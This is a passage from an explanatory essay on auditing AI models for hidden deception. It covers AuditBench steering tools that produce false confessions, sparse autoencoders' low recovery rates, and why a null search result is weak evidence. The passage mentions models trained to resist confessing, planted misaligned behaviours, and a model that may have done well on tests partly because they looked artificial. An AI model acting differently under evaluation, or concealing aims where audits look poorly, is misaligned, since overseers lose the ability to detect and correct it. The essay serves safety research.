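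In the AuditBench experiments, one tool steers a model along a direction for honesty, computed from pairs of honest and dishonest responses. Steered models often admitted to misaligned behaviour that they did not have. The auditing agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The direction apparently represents something closer to confessing than to telling the truth. The researchers could detect this because they knew which behaviours they had planted in the models, which an auditor of a new model would not know.

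### When a search finds nothing

In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, none of the features that changed during training were related to deception or secrecy. Anthropic counted this as a lack of evidence for deception, but warned that it doesn't conclusively rule deception out. How reassuring such a result is depends on how often the search would detect deception if it were present.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimated this for artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a representation of a secret plan, and that a search would find it 9% of the time if it existed and never report one that doesn't exist. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

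(0.1 × 0.91) ÷ (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9) ≈ 0.092,

so the assessor has learned almost nothing. If the search would succeed 90% of the time, the same result would lower the probability to about 1.1%.

The 9% figure may be too pessimistic for a real model, since a plan that strongly affects behaviour could be easier to find than a typical feature in artificial data. To get a better estimate, researchers would have to run the search on models known to have secret plans that they formed on their own. Researchers have only models with planted plans, for the same reason that they lack labelled examples of deception.

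The search can also fail because the concept isn't active during the test. In the Sonnet audit, the researchers compared features on a particular set of scenarios. If a model considered deception only in situations unlike those scenarios, the comparison would miss it, however good the SAE was.

### A certificate or one layer among several

If Cammarata is right that nearly all neurons have a function people can understand, auditors could conceivably examine a whole network and certify that it contains no dangerous aim. Such a certificate would be very valuable because it wouldn't depend on the model behaving naturally during a test. But the objections about rare cases and combinations of neurons raised against Cammarata's essay apply here too, and no method described so far comes close to answering them.

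The developers make more modest claims in their documents. Anthropic recommends making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluation before release. OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to behave well and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

Another layer adds less if it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal audit misses half. Together they would miss 10% if their failures were independent, as in the robotaxi calculation, but 16% if the audit missed 80% of the models that the tests miss. AuditBench gives some reason to expect such an overlap. The white-box tools made the agent less successful on the hardest models to audit, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessions.

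Evaluators can also use internal evidence to check the tests themselves. The most useful result of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit was that the model may have handled the scenarios well partly because they looked artificial. Evaluators can respond by making the scenarios more realistic, without proving exactly what each feature represents.

Anthropic writes in the same card that even a perfect understanding of a model's behavior in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that evaluators also need to see the model act in fully realistic, high-stakes situations. A certificate based on sampled activations would face a similar difficulty, because somebody has to choose the inputs that produce them.
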